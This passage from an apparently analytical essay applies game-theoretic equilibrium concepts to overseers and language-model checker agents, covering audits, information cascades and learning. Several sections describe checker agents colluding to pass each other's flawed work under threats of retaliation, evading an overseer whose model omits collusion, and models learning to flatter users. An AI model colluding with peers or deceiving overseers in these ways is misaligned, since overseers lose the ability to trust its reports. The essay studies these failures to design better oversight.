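Nobody has yet shown that a group of language-model agents meets both conditions of PBE, and the errors described so far suggest that most groups would not. Economists have developed other equilibrium concepts for players whose beliefs are partly wrong. These concepts place weaker requirements on beliefs than PBE does, unlike refinements such as sequential equilibrium, which are stricter. The weaker concepts differ in which mistakes they allow, and therefore in what an overseer could still rely on.

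### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

In a self-confirming equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best available given its beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything the agent observes during play. An agent's beliefs about things it never observes can be wrong. According to Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Battigalli introduced the idea in 1987, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine did so independently in 1993.

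Take the game in which an overseer accepts approved work and audits rejected work. Suppose the harm from flawed work appears too late for anyone to trace it, so the overseer learns whether work was sound only by auditing it. The overseer could then hold these beliefs indefinitely:

| | Overseer's belief | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Work that is sound | 70% | 50% |
| Checkers that are honest | 80% | 48% |
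| Work that checkers approve | 76% | 76% |
| Rejected work that is flawed | 100% | 100% |
| Approved work that is sound | 92.1% | 65.8% |

The overseer can observe only the third and fourth rows, and its beliefs about both are correct. It believes auditing approved work would lower its payoff by 0.563 each time, so it never audits any. It expects to earn 0.628 per case but actually earns 0.028, whereas it would earn 0.2 by auditing everything.

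Agents' observations can contradict other mistaken beliefs. In an earlier example, everyone believed that 80% of checkers were honest when only 10% were. That outcome was a PBE, but it is not self-confirming, because the overseer would see checkers approve 97% of work when it expected 76%.

Formenti proves that more informative feedback leaves fewer self-confirming outcomes, in a version of the concept where players also suspect that their own models are wrong. In this example, auditing 40 randomly chosen approvals would cast serious doubt on the overseer's belief. If that belief were correct, about three of the approved pieces of work would be flawed, but the audit would find about 14.

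Mistaken distrust would correct itself in this game, because an overseer audits approvals it distrusts. But an agent that stops consulting a peer it distrusts may never discover that the peer was reliable.

Self-confirming equilibrium does not rule out groupthink or collusion. If the prior is accurate, every PBE is also a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, so the information cascade and the deal between two checkers both qualify. Self-confirming equilibrium also allows deals that PBE excludes. Suppose each checker believes that its peer would retaliate forever after a report, but the peer would actually forgive it at once. PBE rules this out because it requires correct beliefs about the peer's strategy. In a self-confirming equilibrium the deal can last, because nobody reports and so nobody discovers that the threat is empty. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games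 with Unawareness* (2021) notes that self-confirming equilibrium requires rational behaviour only along the path of play. A designer could expose the empty threat by instructing one checker to report.

### Underrating what peers know

Eyster and Rabin (2005) studied a different mistake in *Cursed Equilibrium*. In a cursed equilibrium, each agent correctly predicts how often its peers take each action but underestimates how much those actions depend on the peers' private information. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

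Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, illustrate the idea with a trade that happens only if both sides accept. One trader thinks it is equally likely to gain 3 or lose 1 from the trade. The other side knows which it will be, and accepts only when the trader would lose. A fully cursed trader sees that the other side accepts half the time but treats this as unrelated to the value of the trade. It expects to earn ½ × (½ × 3 − ½ × 1) = 0.5, so it accepts, and loses 1 whenever the trade goes through.

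Two versions extend the concept to games in which agents act in turn. In *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023), agents update too little after each action they see:

new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × Bayesian posterior

Here χ is the degree of cursedness, from 0 for an agent that follows Bayes' rule to 1 for one that learns nothing from its peers' actions. In Cohen and Li's version, agents draw correct conclusions from actions they have seen but neglect what unseen actions would reveal. A trader who sees the other side accept first therefore realises that the trade is bad and declines. In Fong and colleagues' version, a trader with χ of at least ½ still accepts.

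The two versions have different effects on cascades. In the row of reviewers whose tests are 70% accurate, agents of Cohen and Li's kind interpret the earlier verdicts correctly, so a cascade still starts after two matching verdicts. Under the other version, a cascade can take longer to start. With χ at 0.8, an agent whose test failed has a belief of only 0.38 after two approvals, so it still rejects. Its belief rises above 0.5 only after five approvals in a row from the start. Five such approvals are right 98.6% of the time, compared with 84.5% for two. Cursed agents can therefore improve the group's judgment by giving too little weight to each other's verdicts, although the early agents are each wrong more often than necessary. If χ is 1, no cascade starts, but every agent is wrong 30% of the time.

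Fong and colleagues' rule fits the models that Hansen and Lee tested better than Cohen and Li's rule does, because those models saw earlier trades and usually ignored them. The models that Hashemi and colleagues tested herded strongly, which looks more like a third mistake, inferential naivety. In a separate paper, Eyster and Rabin call players "inferentially naive" if they fail to appreciate how others draw conclusions from one another. A naive reviewer would treat a hundred approvals as a hundred independent tests, so a published failed test would have almost no effect, even though it could break a cascade among rational reviewers.

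Slow updating also protects colluders. With χ at 0.5, ten approvals in a row lower an overseer's belief that a pair of checkers is honest from 80% to 40%, whereas Bayes' rule would lower it to 10%.

A researcher who knows the peers' strategies can estimate χ from an agent's stated beliefs. If an approval moves the overseer's belief from 0.7 to 0.81 and Bayes' rule gives 0.921, χ is about 0.5. But χ does not describe every failure of language models. The poker updates that Ilanyan and Jain measured were several times too large, and no χ between 0 and 1 produces an update larger than the Bayesian one.

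### Learning within a wrong model

In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, an agent considers a fixed set of hypotheses about how its actions lead to consequences, and the truth may not be among them. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, require each agent's strategy to be optimal given its belief, and its belief to include only the hypotheses that fit the data best. Leaving out private signals, they measure the misfit of a hypothesis θ as

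K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × Σ Q(y | x) × ln[Q(y | x) ÷ Qθ(y | x)]

where σ(x) is how often the agent takes action x, Q(y | x) is the true probability of consequence y, and Qθ(y | x) is its probability under the hypothesis. The agent's own behaviour affects the fit, because it determines which data the agent sees.

If the set of hypotheses contains the truth, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. If the data also identify a single best hypothesis, including for actions the agent does not take, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Fully cursed equilibrium is a special case of Berk-Nash equilibrium in which agents assume that their peers' actions are independent of the truth.

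Suppose an overseer consults three copies of one model, each right 80% of the time, on questions where "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. The overseer considers every possible accuracy above 50% but assumes that the copies make independent errors. After unlimited data, it reaches these conclusions:

| How the copies behave | What the overseer sees | Accuracy it infers for each copy | Its confidence when all agree | How often they are right when all agree |
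|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer as one | Answers and outcomes | 80% | 98.5% | 80% |
| Always answer as one | Answers only | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Answer as one on a quarter of questions | Answers and outcomes | 80% | 98.5% | 91% |
| Answer as one on a quarter of questions | Answers only | 86% | 99.6% | 91% |

Seeing the outcomes corrects the overseer's estimate of each copy's accuracy but not how much it trusts their agreement. If it sees only the answers, it takes shared errors as evidence of accuracy. Suppose accepting a right answer is worth 1, accepting a wrong one is worth −9, and an audit is worth 0.2. If the copies always give the same answer, an overseer that sees the outcomes expects 0.85 from accepting it, so it accepts instead of auditing and gets −1 on average.

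The agent in Esponda and Pouzo's theory never questions its set of hypotheses, so it never notices that one unanimous answer in five is wrong, as a person eventually would. The behaviour of such agents may never settle, but Esponda and Pouzo prove that if it does, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

One remedy is to let the overseer consider how often the copies give one shared answer instead of answering independently. It would then learn the correct figure of 91% in the third row if it observed outcomes, but not from the answers alone, because accurate copies with independent errors can agree just as often as less accurate copies with shared errors.

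Berk-Nash equilibrium therefore allows groupthink, an overseer that trusts the result too much, and collusion that goes unrecognised. If an overseer's hypotheses do not include collusion, two checkers that agree because of a secret deal will look like two very accurate checkers.

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply a related concept to language models. They argue that a model can learn to flatter users because it cannot distinguish approval from accuracy, and that the approval it then receives reinforces the mistake. They report that experiments with six model families matched their predictions. They recommend changing the hypotheses an agent can consider, not only its rewards. Their theory concerns single agents, and their experiments measured behaviour, which can be consistent with a mistaken belief without showing that the model holds it.

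### When learning leads to equilibrium

Some learners do correct their mistakes. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game come to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium if they follow Bayes' rule, respond optimally to their beliefs, and have priors with a "grain of truth", which give zero probability only to events that truly have zero probability. The players' forecasts of play then become accurate, though the players may still be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

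Kang's *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, from March 2026, extends this result to agents that best-respond to a single strategy sampled from their beliefs, and so need not respond optimally at first. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected loss from using a single draw is at most

1 − Σ p²

where p is the probability the agent assigns to each possible strategy. With two possibilities at 90% and 10%, the loss is at most 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is at most 0.02.

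The guarantee for this rule requires that all agents see each other's actions and that the game is not one of a class, such as rock-paper-scissors, in which learning and optimal play can conflict. Each agent must also consider a finite list of strategies for its peers. The list must contain the true strategy, every strategy on it must give every action at least some minimum probability, and play must eventually distinguish the true strategy from the others. Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero, play eventually stays within ε of an equilibrium in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing its strategy.

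These assumptions are hard to satisfy together. An agent that has learned its peer's strategy will nearly always play its best response, so the probability of its other actions falls towards zero. But its strategy must also be on the list of those its peer considers possible, and every strategy on that list gives each action at least a minimum probability. Adding small random mistakes solves this, but the mistakes limit how close play can get to equilibrium. Oversight is also difficult because a checker's peers often can't see its most important action, which is whether it really examined the work.

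Kang tested the idea with pairs of Qwen 3.5-27B agents that played five games for 200 rounds, with 20 runs of each. One group of agents chose actions directly, a second predicted their peer's next move and responded to it, and a third used Kang's rule and simulated future rounds to compare strategies. The table shows how often play in rounds 161–180 matched any listed equilibrium, and how often it matched a specific cooperative equilibrium after agents were prompted to expect it.

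| Game | Any: direct | Any: predict | Any: Kang's rule | Cooperative: direct | Cooperative: predict | Cooperative: Kang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 92.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 60% | 100% | 87.8% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Sales promotions | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |
| Helper and recipient | 64.5% | 100% | 97.2% | 0% | 0% | 93.3% |
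| Buying goods of unknown quality | 0% | 100% | 89.8% | 0% | 0% | 93.5% |

When agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, Kang's rule still reached the cooperative equilibrium 71–98% of the time.

The results show that a suitable procedure can make a model's play much more stable. They are weaker evidence about ordinary agents, since agents that chose directly did worst. The cooperative test also put the expected strategy in the prompt, so it shows that agents could follow an equilibrium but not that they could find one themselves. Actions that match the equilibrium also do not show that the agents would have carried out the punishments that support it.

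Agents' success in these games could be a problem for an overseer. In the sales game, two sellers take turns offering promotions, and in equilibrium they respond to any departure with two rounds of price war. Two checkers could use a similar threat to sustain a deal to pass each other's flawed work, and agents that plan ahead would be better at keeping the deal. Kang's theorem does not rule out this collusion, because it does not specify which equilibrium the agents will reach. It does not rule out groupthink either, because a group can also settle on an equilibrium in which its members ignore their own evidence.

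### What transcripts can reveal

The concepts also differ in how much of each a designer could check from records of what agents wrote and did:

| Concept | What transcripts can test | What else the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming equilibrium | Whether agents' forecasts match what they later observed | Their beliefs about actions nobody took |
| Cursed equilibrium | Whether agents update too little after a peer acts | The strategy of each type of peer |
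| Berk-Nash equilibrium | Whether agents are overconfident when peers agree, if outcomes are known | The hypotheses an agent can consider |
| Nash equilibrium in repeated play | Whether actions match a known equilibrium | How agents would respond to a deviation |

Self-confirming equilibrium is the most realistic target of these. Cursed and Berk-Nash equilibrium are more useful for diagnosing mistakes than as design targets, and the guarantee of Nash play depends on priors that a designer can rarely verify. A designer can check the beliefs in a self-confirming equilibrium by asking an agent to forecast, for example, how often a checker will approve or how often an audit will find a flaw, and comparing the forecasts with the records. This protects only against mistakes that the feedback can reveal. Random audits of approved work, test cases with known answers and staged reports of misconduct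 would all let the designer test beliefs that the records could not otherwise contradict.
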